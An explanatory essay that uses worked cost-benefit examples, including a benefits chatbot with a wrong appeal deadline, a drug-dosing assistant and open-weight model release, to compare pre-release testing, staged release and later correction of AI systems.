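
New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law, a failure that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to inadequate testing. Suppose an advice service uses a similar chatbot to tell people the deadlines for appealing decisions about their welfare benefits. For one benefit, it gives the limit as 60 days instead of 30, and two people a day will miss the deadline as a result. The service learns of the error when a tribunal rejects someone's late appeal, and corrects the answer on day 40.

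The chatbot's other answers help five people a day meet deadlines they would otherwise have missed. Lawyers could check every answer before launch, but this would take 30 days and catch only 90% of such errors. Alternatively, the service could offer the chatbot to a tenth of its users for the first 40 days.

| Choice | Deadlines missed because of the error | Deadlines missed for lack of the chatbot | Total |
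|---|---|---|---|
| Later correction | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged release | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Prior check | 8 | 150 | 158 |

Later correction is the best choice here, and it would work better if the service kept users' contact details. Anyone who received a benefits decision and asked about it in the last 30 days can still appeal in time, so prompt messages could help about 60 of the 80 people appeal before the deadline.

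The choice depends most on how long the error lasts. Without those messages, the prior check prevents 1.8 missed deadlines for each day the error would have lasted, but its 30-day delay causes 150, so the check is better if the error would last more than 83 days. It could easily last that long, because people whose appeals fail may blame themselves and never complain to the service. Having a lawyer review a sample of answers every week after launch would find the error sooner without delaying the chatbot.

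### A flawed safety test

When a safety test is flawed, the error is harder to see, because a pass looks the same whether or not the test works. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure partly to one of the tool's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Past records contained that information, but a doctor who needs a prediction hasn't yet prescribed them.

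Now suppose an AI assistant that recommends drug doses has passed its safety test, and the developer wants to release it to 1,000 clinics. There is a 10% chance that the test missed a serious fault. If it did, the assistant will put ten patients a day in hospital, all of whom will recover, and the clinics will take 40 days to notice. If the assistant is sound, it will prevent one hospital stay a day.

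The developer could instead start with 50 clinics for 20 days and have pharmacists review every dose, which would catch 90% of such faults. Or it could commission a second, independent test, which would take 60 days and catch 80%.

| Choice | Expected hospital stays from the fault | Expected stays from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere, correct later | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Staged release | 5 | 17 | 22 |
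| Second test before any release | 8 | 54 | 62 |

Staged release does best because it exposes the assistant to real patients while few are at risk, and the flawed test may not have resembled those patients. The figure of five includes the faults the pharmacists miss.

If the chance of a hidden fault fell below about 5%, releasing the assistant everywhere would be better, because a staged release would mostly delay a sound product. If evaluators could finish the second test in 15 days instead of 60, the total for that test would fall to about 21.5, slightly better than staged release. Faster testing can therefore improve safety more than requiring more tests.

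### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who wants to keep a dangerous version can do so, even after the developer releases a corrected one. The usual form of staged release, which gives the weights to one group before others, doesn't help because a single member of the first group could pass them to everybody.

In this example, a developer sees a 1% chance that criminals could use its model for attacks that current defences can't stop. Those attacks would cost $2 billion a month for the ten months defenders would need to catch up, or $20 billion in total. Publishing a safe model would benefit its users by $30 million a month.

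A two-month check costs $60 million in delayed benefits and $5 million in staff time. It also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model and delaying it by another six months, which adds about $18 million. The total cost is $83 million. The check catches 80% of dangerous models, so it prevents an expected loss of

$$0.01 \times 0.8 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$160\text{ million}$$

Checking the model before releasing its weights does nearly twice as much good as harm. During those two months, the developer could recover some of the delayed benefits by offering the model on its own computers, where the developer could still withdraw it. The check should cover the model with its safeguards removed, because people who download the weights can remove those safeguards.

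The choice reverses if another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model. The first developer's weights then add harm only until the other model appears, so if that happens within about five months, the check's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about restrictions that gain only a few months. But if every developer reasons this way, all of them will publish early because they expect the others to. A rule that applies to all developers could restore the full ten months, while a rule in one country might not.

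The 1% is the weakest number in the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates aren't based on any record of similar events, and that different forecasters' figures often vary by orders of magnitude. An overseer can avoid some of this difficulty by working out the lowest risk that would justify the check, which is about 0.5% here. Judging whether the chance of disaster is above or below that threshold is easier than estimating the chance itself. If credible estimates fall both above and below it, the overseer still has a reason to check first, because the developer can publish a wrongly delayed model later at a known loss, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after it is published.
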